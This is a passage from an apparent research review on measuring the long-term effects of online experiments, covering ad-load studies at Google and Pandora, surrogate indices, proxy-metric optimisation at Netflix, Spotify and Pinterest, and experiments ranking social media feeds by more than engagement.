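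### Learning to ignore advertisements

Advertising is the best-studied case because showing more ads obviously brings in more money at first, and a long-term loss is plausible. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness", in which users become less inclined to click on ads after seeing poor ones. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they explain why comparing a change's effect in month one with its effect in month three didn't work. The immediate effect drifts with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small drifts can hide the slow change in users.

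Google's solution was to show both groups the same ads after a few months. Any remaining difference in clicking must then come from what users learned earlier. This method gives no results until the end, so to follow the learning as it happens, Google also draws a fresh random sample each day from users who normally get the old version and shows them the new one for that day only. It compares them with people who have had the new version for weeks. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day and differ only in what they saw before.

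After each of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved roughly exponentially towards a new level, at the same learning rate each time. The level depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google tracks browser cookies rather than people, so an oddity of long-lived cookies could in principle produce this pattern. Hohnhold and colleagues reasonably reply that such an oddity would be unlikely to correlate with ad quality.

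Based on these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for the business, but they don't give revenue figures. They are more cautious about the internet at large, suggesting that fewer ads could be "long-term neutral, or even positive" for business.

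### Twenty-one months at Pandora

The most detailed public experiment comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, followed almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got different combinations of ad breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average ads per break (one, one and a half or two). Another 10% kept the usual schedule. Pandora couldn't always find an ad to fill a slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile app, so listeners in the lowest group actually heard 2.7 ads an hour and those in the highest heard 5.0.

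By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. More ads reduced listening throughout the experiment, but the effect grew slowly. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% at the end, and the effect mostly levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two could therefore have understated the loss by a factor of three. About four fifths of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, rather than listening less per day, which may be why the full loss took so long to appear.

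The threefold error probably wouldn't have changed the decision. One extra ad per hour is a 28% increase on the usual 3.6. If listening falls by 2.1%, the total number of ads that people hear still rises by about 25%. Unless advertisers would have paid much less per ad, more advertising would still have brought in more ad revenue after 21 months. On these numbers, the short-term gain shrinks slightly but doesn't become a loss, at least for the company. Goli and colleagues don't make this calculation, and their agreement with Pandora rules out a full analysis of costs and benefits.

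Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Some people subscribed because the ads had made the free service more annoying, and a company that tracked subscription revenue would have counted those subscriptions as a success.

A second Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024), included more than seven million users and ran for 18 months. After ad load changed, subscriptions took less than six months to settle, while listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore capture all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

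#### Could Pandora have skipped the experiment?

Companies have years of user records, which they could use to estimate long-term effects. Goli and colleagues tried this with the 18 million listeners in the control group, some of whom happened to hear more ads than others. The table gives the estimated change in listening time for each extra ad per hour.

| Method | Change in hours listened |
|---|---|
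| Random assignment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer ads | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups | −11.5% |

One likely reason for the error is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the available ads and then hear fewer per hour. Heavy listening therefore lowers the rate of ads, but in the records it looks as if ads drove listeners away. An analysis that followed the same people over 20 months, about the right length of time, still overstated the effect of ads on listening hours roughly threefold.

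The records wrongly suggested that more ads made people less likely to subscribe, when in fact ads made them more likely to. Adding the listeners' details pushed the estimate further from the truth. The false result was also plausible, since ads could put people off Pandora altogether. Neither more inputs nor a longer record could replace random assignment here, because without the experiment nobody could have known that the extra inputs had made the estimate worse.

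### How often the sign changes

Most participants at the 2026 workshop did not think reversals were a widespread problem. They agreed that public accounts probably overstate them, because a reversal makes a better story than a result that lasts. They named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality and relevance, which includes the Facebook, YouTube and Bing cases; "hyper monetization" on gaming platforms, which raises revenue until players leave; and certain pricing tests, such as Airbnb's, where the best price for a night depends on how much time remains before the stay. The pricing reversals look more like a measurement problem than delayed harm to customers.

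Some evidence suggests that short-term gains rarely turn into long-term losses. In 2012, Microsoft's researchers looked back over their tests and "could not find a single experiment" in which a statistically significant effect in one direction had become significant in the other. At Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests.

Effects often shrink or grow over time. When Pinterest added badges (the small alerts on an app's icon), daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, the increase in daily viewers grew over more than four months.

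The gains from engagement ranking seem to last. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and these users still spend less time on the service and return less often than other users. Twitter started such a group in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that its members saw about 38% fewer posts per day. The standard feeds also take quality into account, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of optimising for engagement. But they are evidence against the simple argument that optimising for clicks drives users away.

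How reassuring these results are depends on the time spans. Netflix compared two weeks with two months, but the reversals at YouTube and Facebook had shown up by three months, one year and two years, so a two-month check could have missed all of them. Microsoft's criterion also requires two significant results, so a clear early gain that turned into a loss too small to detect would not count.

The share of all experiments whose results reverse is also the wrong measure of the risk, because it includes many tests, such as those of button labels, that nobody expects to affect trust over two years. If only 1% of a platform's 10,000 yearly tests reversed, short-term results would still mislead it 100 times a year. By the workshop's own account, those cases would be concentrated in decisions about content quality and how hard to press users for money, which are the decisions that critics of narrow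 metrics worry about most. The share of quality changes that reverse is unknown, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

### Which experiments get to run long

Existing long experiments are an unrepresentative sample. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad, and reserve long holdouts for their most important launches. They therefore almost never measure obviously harmful changes for two years. This selection could hide or exaggerate reversals, depending on which changes teams keep testing.

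A long holdout also rarely compares two fixed products. Facebook's ranking system kept changing during those two years, so the later result may partly reflect terms or features that didn't exist at the start. Short tests are distorted too, because they mostly enrol heavy users and can miss anyone who doesn't log in during the test.

Facebook's experiment probably understates the harm of ranking without quality terms. Facebook removed the terms for only a small group of users, so publishers had almost no new reason to produce clickbait. If it had removed them for everyone, publishers would presumably have produced more of it, and the feed would have got worse.

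Outsiders can check very little of this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregated results and submit to independent audits. That would help, but if a change protects users, a long holdout leaves some people without that protection for longer. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes a related practice, in which the company exempts a small share of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to learn what enforcement achieves.

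### Coming back is not the same as being better off

Nearly all these experiments use a business outcome, such as visits, hours or retention, as their final measure. Retention is arguably a rough guide to welfare. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher who co-wrote both workshop reports, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it.

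However, people may keep returning to a service that gives them very little. Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model return as long as a visit is worth more than the alternative, so retention would be the same for a service worth 10 to them and for one that moreish content had reduced to 1. People whose friends are all on the same network might even return to a service that makes their lives worse. On this view, the Facebook and YouTube reversals are evidence that low-quality content eventually hurts the company, but weaker evidence about its effect on users. They don't help identify content that harms people without driving them away.

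Researchers can use a holdout to measure effects on users' welfare. Facebook had kept a random group of users free of ads for years to track its business, and researchers later used the group to study the users themselves. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) reports that this nine-year experiment found no significant difference in welfare between people who saw ads and people who didn't. A company that already runs a retention holdout could survey the users in it in the same way at little extra cost.

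## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term signals

A company that tests 10,000 changes a year can't run every test for two years. It also can't rely on its user records alone to estimate long-term effects, an approach that gave badly wrong answers at Pandora. A surrogate index combines those records with a short experiment. The experiment measures how a change affects some early signals, and the company uses its records only to estimate what those signals usually lead to.

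### How the index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for an analyst with two datasets. One comes from a new experiment and shows who received the change and how everyone behaved in the short term, but the long-term outcome hasn't happened yet. The other consists of older records, which contain the same short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, but not who received the change.

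The analyst starts with the records and fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from the short-term signals S and background characteristics X, such as age. For each person, the model gives μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the average long-term outcome of people with the same signals and characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the groups:

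estimated long-term effect = average μ(S, X) with the change − average μ(S, X) without it

In a randomised experiment with a linear model, the estimated long-term effect is roughly b1 × d1 + b2 × d2 + ..., where each d is the change's effect on one short-term signal and each b is that signal's weight, estimated from the records. Suppose a video service cares about how many days people use it over six months. In its records, each extra day of use in the first two weeks goes with 6 more days of use over the six months, and each extra hour of watching goes with 0.5 more days. If a new ranking adds 0.05 days and 0.4 hours in a two-week test, the estimated long-term gain is 6 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 days.

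The records therefore determine how much weight an hour gets relative to a day, which a designer with two objectives would otherwise have to decide. That weighting applies only to the long-term outcome the company has chosen, which here is still a measure of use.

### What has to be true

Besides random assignment in the new experiment, the estimate depends on three conditions. First, the new ranking's whole effect on the long-term outcome must pass through the signals. If the ranking also erodes viewers' trust, and neither days nor hours in the first two weeks reflect this, the index leaves it out. Second, no unmeasured factor can affect both the signals and the outcome. People with a lot of free time watch more both this week and six months from now, so the records exaggerate how much an extra hour this week increases later viewing. Athey and colleagues call the first two conditions together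 *surrogacy*.

Finally, the relation between signals and outcome in the earlier data must still hold in the new experiment, an assumption called *comparability*. A post on the World Bank's development blog describes a case where this is doubtful, in which an analyst measures the early effects of job training in Guatemala and then uses Mexican social security data to predict the later ones.

Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications, so the analyst can't check them with only these two sets of data. If surrogacy or comparability fails, the calculation still correctly gives the change's effect on the index, but the effect on the long-term outcome could be quite different or even have the opposite sign.

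Statisticians call this kind of sign error the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose the loss of trust in the video example eventually reduces use by 0.8 days. The true effect is then −0.3 days, while the index predicts a gain of 0.5. Each step looked sound because the ranking raised both signals, and both were associated with more later use in the records. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube show that early and late effects can also differ in sign on real services.

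Adding signals can make surrogacy more plausible. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a shop has data from informative advertisements, where people who click are often interested and go on to buy. The shop then tests a clickbait advertisement, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based on clicks alone overestimates the resulting sales. Adding time spent on the shop's website reduces the error, because people tricked into clicking mostly leave quickly. This is a good theoretical case for using different kinds of signal, but it depends on the second signal not failing in the same way as the first.

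The index predicts the after-effects of a treatment that ends, such as a job training course. But nearly every change to an online service, such as a new ranking system, stays in place and keeps affecting people after the test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the standard index is biased for such changes unless the continued exposure has no effect of its own. They extended the method to allow for continued exposure and tested it on two experiments at WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social network, each with more than a million users. Their version reduced the bias by about 60% on average compared with two simple baselines, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay constant.

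### Nine years of job training

The original test of the surrogate index used a Californian programme from the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside county had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years (36 quarters). The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

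Athey and colleagues treated this as unknown. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other counties, using each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. They then applied it to the early results from Riverside. The table compares the index's predictions with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far would last.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
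|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index predicted the effect on employment nearly correctly, while the simpler approach predicted almost twice the true effect. The programme's benefits faded, and the records from other counties showed how quickly early employment tends to fade. The results for earnings were similar. The true gain was $249 a quarter, and the estimate from six quarters of data was $239 with the index and $327 without it.

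The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which makes the task look a little easier than it was. Excluding them doesn't change the conclusion. The figures imply an effect of about 5.3 points over the remaining 30 quarters, and the index implied about 5.0.

With one quarter of data, however, the index was much too low and the simple approach was closer. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all 36. They also used the full data to test the assumptions. From about the fifth quarter, the whole effect seemed to operate through the employment signals. The comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same employment in the first six quarters. The estimate may have been good anyway because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out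 when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's.

Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. So the estimate was accurate because the assumption happened to be nearly true in this case. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies can reuse an index in the kind of programme where it has worked.

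### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

The Netflix comparison mentioned earlier tested a surrogate index. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments that together compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. It checked how well an index based on the first 14 days of data could predict each version's effect on a daily metric averaged over 63 days.

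The two methods led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time. Agreement was easy to achieve, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right for the roughly 79% of versions that had none at two months. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, 7.5 percentage points more than the two-month results did, so the methods could have agreed on at most 92.5% of versions.

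The figures for launches are more informative. Suppose Netflix launched every version with a significant gain in the index. Of those versions, 79% also had a significant gain at two months (the *precision*). They include 65% of all versions with a significant gain at two months (the *recall*) and none that were significantly harmful at that point.

Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 50% more tests to make up for it, while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This is a sensible argument about the pace of improvement, but it doesn't cover slow harms, which may not show up in two months either.

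The study also isn't evidence for using diverse signals. The index consisted of one metric's values on the first 14 days, and those days made up 22% of the average it was predicting. Its success shows that a metric's early values predict its two-month average well, at least for changes to personalisation at a subscription service. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether surveys or quality ratings would have improved the prediction.

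### What companies have learned about prediction

Sigerson and colleagues report that a metric's own early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its long-term value, and most experts at the 2026 workshop on long-term evaluation had reached the same view. The participants generally judged a predictor by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is an easier standard than getting the size of the effect right.

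They also described cases where a more complex index may do better than a metric's early value. A test shorter than a month can't measure monthly users. Travel bookings are so rare that a company needs earlier signs of intent. Early revenue may be a poor guide to later revenue when a service can raise it at the expense of engagement. Early values may also mislead when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one. These exceptions matter because companies would most like a warning about decisions such as pressing users for money or redesigning a product.

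Participants preferred simple indices to elaborate ones because managers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it rose. An index also usually gives a much narrower margin of error than the long-term outcome would, but that margin doesn't include the chance that the index's assumptions are false. Even so, two companies reported that decisions based on an index from user records agreed well with decisions based on long-term results.

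Where possible, participants prefer to learn how early effects relate to late ones from past experiments rather than from records, but few companies have run enough experiments. An index with ten signals needs at least ten suitable long experiments, and even then noise can create a false relation. If one group happens to contain more keen users, its early and late results will both be high. A set of experiments in which nothing was changed would therefore still show a strong link between early and late results.

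Evidence from the delivery company DoorDash supports their preference. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 experiments to see whether data from the first 20 days could predict the effect on day 55. If the assumptions of a linear surrogate index held, the effect of a change would develop over time in the same way as the metric. The two developed differently, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 40,000 times.

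Hartog and colleagues predict late effects directly from the early effects in similar past experiments. They found no significant improvement when they added the control group's levels of each metric as inputs. Their data contained only group averages, so they could not compare their method directly with a surrogate index built on individual customers' records.

Even the simplest predictor needs some long experiments, because a company has no other way to test it. The workshop's participants thought one or a few long experiments could be enough to evaluate an existing index, but far too few to build one.

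### Where an extra signal helped

The clearest gain from an added signal comes from a survey at Meta. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked separate samples of similar size whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

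They then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day. A model with four weeks of engagement history, the same day's activity and basic demographic data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Among people with little engagement history, accuracy rose less, from 73% to 76%, but the model's ranking of people by their chance of returning improved more.

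The improvement came from asking people to forecast the behaviour that the model was trying to predict. The other two questions made no significant difference, so the result doesn't show that surveys in general improve prediction. One of those two asked whether a video was worth people's time, which is arguably closer to what critics of engagement care about. It may have made no difference because the engagement data already contained that information, or because finding a video worthwhile has little to do with opening the app the next day. Either way, a company that keeps only the signals that predict retention could discard the ones closest to users' welfare.

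Meta also used the survey in ranking. Engineers trained a model to predict how each person would answer for each video, then moved videos up or down if the model's confidence was high enough. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Negative reactions changed more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. These results suggest that people liked the videos better, but Bakhshi and colleagues say the test doesn't establish longer-run value.

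A second signal can also reduce noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers a company that can measure its main metric during the test, though too noisily to be much use, and also has a proxy that responds more strongly to changes but matters less. Chou derives the weighted average of the two that leads to the best launch decisions. The proxy should get more weight when the true effects on it closely follow those on the main metric, and less as the experiment grows, because a larger sample makes the main metric more precise.

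At Netflix, Chou applied this to 15 tests with 50 new versions, using plays as the main metric and clicks as the proxy. Clicks were about six times as sensitive. In a typical test, with 5 million people in each group, the best mix was 52% clicks and 48% plays. In the largest tests, with 25 million, it was about 90% plays. At every size, the mix had a higher estimated return than either metric alone.

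Chou's simulations also show that if a company relies on the proxy alone, larger experiments make it more likely to launch changes that do nothing for the main metric. This happens because larger experiments can detect smaller effects on the proxy. Similarly, in the earlier calculation with shared errors, more of the same kind of signal could not replace a different kind. Chou's main metric is measured at the same time as the proxy, though, so the study supports combining signals but doesn't test whether they predict long-term outcomes.

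### Training on the prediction

So far the predictor has only helped people judge finished changes. A company can also train its recommendation system to increase the predicted outcome, which makes the prediction an objective and puts it under far more optimization pressure.

Spotify uses early listening data to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to over 60 days, since waiting 60 days for results would leave it with no data on new releases. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) describes a model that learns how early listening relates to later listening from the complete 60-day histories of older shows. When a new show appears, the model starts with a broad estimate of its long-term appeal and narrows it each day using data on whether listeners return. To choose a recommendation, the system draws a random value from the range of plausible estimates for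 each show and recommends the show with the highest value. Shows with uncertain prospects therefore get some exposure, and the system learns about them quickly.

In an A/B test on Spotify's live service, which has hundreds of millions of users, this system performed better than one that didn't use the gradual feedback, and Spotify now uses it regularly. The real 60-day result eventually replaces the prediction for every recommendation, so an early signal that stops predicting later listening can mislead the system about a particular show for two months at most. But the early signals and the 60-day result both measure listening, so Spotify has extended its objective over a longer period without adding a different kind of goal.

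Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, used a wider range of behaviour. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, first looked for signs that an occasional user was about to become a regular one. They expanded 174 measurements of a day's activity to about a thousand by combining them. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted regular use. Once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen, clicks and brief looks at many topics predicted a lower chance of regular use, although they had seemed to predict a higher one. Without the adjustment, Pinterest could have trained its system to encourage the wrong behaviour.

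Pinterest then added three rewards to its ranking system. One favours images that lead to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the session, another penalises images that people open and quickly abandon, and the third favours images that draw someone into a new interest. Each test on the home page covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. "Successful sessions", those with at least one action such as a save or a search, rose by between 0.1% and 0.36%. The system was trained to produce saves, so this measure partly counts what it was rewarded for. The number of weekly users, a more independent check, rose by about 0.1% in the test of the reward for deeper sessions.

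Pinterest initially counted an image as abandoned if someone closed it within one second. Penalising these images improved the overall results for the home page, but Wang and colleagues kept measuring and saw retention and engagement decline among less regular users. These users often do something useful after a shorter look, so the rule was penalising images they valued. The new ranking had also drawn activity away from other parts of the service. Pinterest cut the limit to half a second for less regular users, and in a month-long test both they and the more regular users showed positive trends.

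### Does the predictor survive being optimised?

Pinterest's penalty passed an analysis of past data and then an initial live test before the problem appeared. The relation in the past data held on average, but it didn't hold for every user once the system acted on it. Pinterest found the failure by measuring results for longer and by type of user, and it would have needed to do this even with a more elaborate predictor.

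Sigerson and colleagues report a simpler example from a participant at the 2026 workshop. Past experiments might show that people who use an app on day 7 tend to be using it on day 60, presumably because they have found something they like. To raise day-7 use, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days. Many people will open the app on day 7, and the index will predict a large long-term gain, although nobody likes the app any better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of problem causal failure.

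Adding another signal would help here if the notifications didn't also raise it. Time spent in the app on day 7 might show that people were closing it immediately, just as time on the website exposed the clickbait advertisement. But if the team is also rewarded for time spent, it has a reason to find notifications that raise both signals. A predictor that worked for ranking changes may therefore fail for notifications, and one that worked for last year's notifications may fail for this year's.

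Prediction can still be a useful objective. The live tests at Spotify and Pinterest found gains, and both companies were optimising for something better than the next click. It is not yet clear how long the gains last. A ranking change can take about a month to reach half its full effect on daily users, so Meta's two-week test and Pinterest's month-long ones may have ended with half or more of the effect still to come. To find out whether the prediction still holds, a company would have to keep some users on the old objective for many months after launch and compare the predicted gain with the actual one.

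## Experiments that rank social media by more than engagement

Companies mostly judge a change to their ranking by whether people keep using the service. Academic researchers have studied other things a feed might affect, such as anger, loneliness and dislike of political opponents. Many worked without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that record, rearrange or hide posts on volunteers' screens.

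### How ranking works

When someone opens a social media app, a model estimates how likely that person is to take each of several actions on each available post. The platform multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = weight of a like × probability of a like + weight of a reply × probability of a reply + ...

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used ten such predictions, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Cunningham and colleagues note that a full formula often has hundreds more terms, and that platforms have no agreed way to find the weights that would keep the most people coming back.

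A platform can put survey answers into the same formula. It trains a model to predict each user's answer, as Meta did with its survey about returning, and gives that prediction its own weight. In the table's invented example, the survey asks whether a post was worth the user's time.

| Post | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Score from engagement | "Worth my time" (weight 2) | Score with survey |
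|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about a politician | 10% | 8% | 0.90 | 30% | 1.50 |
| Neighbour's guide to fixing a boiler | 20% | 3% | 0.50 | 70% | 1.90 |

The survey term reverses the order here at any weight above 1, but real predictions are much less clear-cut. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at about 0.2, where 0 would be useless and 1 perfect.

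Suppose half of all answers are "yes". With a correlation of 0.2, about two thirds of a well-calibrated model's predictions would lie between 40% and 60%, so predictions as far apart as 30% and 70% would be rare. If the model predicted 45% for the angry post and 55% for the boiler guide, the survey term would need a weight above 4 to reverse their order. A platform that adds a survey term to its objective may therefore find that few rankings change unless it gives this fairly noisy estimate a large weight.

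### The case for engagement

The long holdouts suggested that people use engagement-ranked feeds more than chronological ones. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) estimates that in platforms' own experiments, engagement ranking typically increases daily users by 1 to 9% and time spent by at least 10% over the long run. The full difference is probably larger, because every like or comment also gives someone else a reason to return. Cunningham compares the practice to a bestseller list, because people's attention is limited and a random selection would waste it.

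The same essay explains that engagement measures a post's immediate appeal, which is enough for judging a joke but not for judging whether a news story is true. As the reversals at Facebook and YouTube suggested, demoting clickbait and similar posts often raises retention, but demoting abuse, hate speech or hyper-partisan politics often lowers it. If that is right, optimizing for long-term retention would reduce clickbait but not abuse, and a platform that wanted less abuse would have to make that a separate part of its objective.

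A feed that keeps people coming back could also make them angrier at their political opponents. One way to test this is to remove the ranking. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The feeds became more political, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook users saw less uncivil content, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

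The rise in untrustworthy posts is weak evidence for ranking by engagement alone, because here too the normal feeds included terms for quality. The result on political feelings is more of a problem for critics, because if the algorithm were driving people apart, three months without it should have helped.

However, removing an algorithm may not undo its effects. On X, formerly Twitter, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others. People whose algorithm was switched on used the platform more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). Switching it off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed. People who followed new accounts because of the algorithm presumably still see them in a chronological feed. But neither switch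 changed how people felt about the opposing party, so this asymmetry can't fully explain the 2020 result.

### What users say about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking selects what people want to see, given the accounts they already follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every tweet.

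The table compares the engagement-ranked tweets with the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied in the chronological timeline.

| Answer | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet makes me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers reported that the tweets made them feel angrier but also slightly happier. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4, rather than readers, judge the tweets.

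People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they valued the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. This suggests that engagement is a passable proxy for what people want in general but a bad one for political content.

The researchers then rebuilt each person's feed from their answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed, but largely because more of them matched the reader's views. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

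Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study that defined groups by race or religion, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove that preference.

In a further simulation, if a person had rated two tweets equally, the one without attacks on political opponents went first. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more from their own side. Adding this second objective fixed a fault in the first, but someone had to decide that hostility should count against a tweet even if the reader wanted it.

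These rebuilt feeds probably overstate the method's benefits in one respect, because they used people's real answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on predictions that may correlate with those answers at only 0.2. They probably also understate the benefits in another, because they drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single point in time.

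### Surveys, controls and approval across divides

Platforms that survey users have found that the wording strongly affects the answers. "Worth your time" sets a low bar, and on five-point scales users rarely answer anything but 4 or 5. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Cunningham's essay adds that survey answers tend to follow engagement closely, and that people often rate misinformation as informative. Still, when Facebook included predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey in its ranking of political content, in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

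Platforms also test several wordings of a survey question and keep the one whose answers best match their existing measures of quality. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. This is a reasonable way to find a useful question, but the resulting signal reflects the company's judgement as well as the users'. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that an innocuous question can be used to justify a more controversial intervention.

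User controls, such as buttons for blocking a topic or seeing less of something, seem a more direct way to learn what people want, but usually at most a few percent of a platform's users use them. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. A small group can also abuse controls, for instance by reporting posts its members merely disagree with.

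Rare signals can still be useful for training. Facebook built a model to predict dislikes from actions such as clicking the "X" in the corner of a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

Another option, *diverse approval*, uses ordinary ratings and engagement, so users don't have to answer extra questions. It ranks a post higher if people who usually disagree have responded well to it. A few hundred likes from each camp count for more than a thousand from one. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with engagement from one side. Twitter uses a similar rule to decide which user-written corrections to show.

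These experiments had not produced large changes in people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower goals are easier to reach. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with other people by 2%, but found no effect on general well-being.

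### Ranking against political hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 that targeted hostility directly instead of relying on what users said they wanted. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperating with it and support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

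The 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the treatment groups used rearranged feeds. Pushing flagged posts far down the feed cut exposure to them by 91% and raised warmth towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment with different people, adding flagged posts raised exposure by 23% and lowered warmth by 2.5 degrees.

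The margin of error for each estimate runs from nearly zero to more than four degrees, but the opposite results from separate groups make chance a less likely explanation. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions in surveys within the feed. By the end of the week there was no significant difference in the emotions people recalled, so those effects were probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

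#### Five alternative rankings over six months

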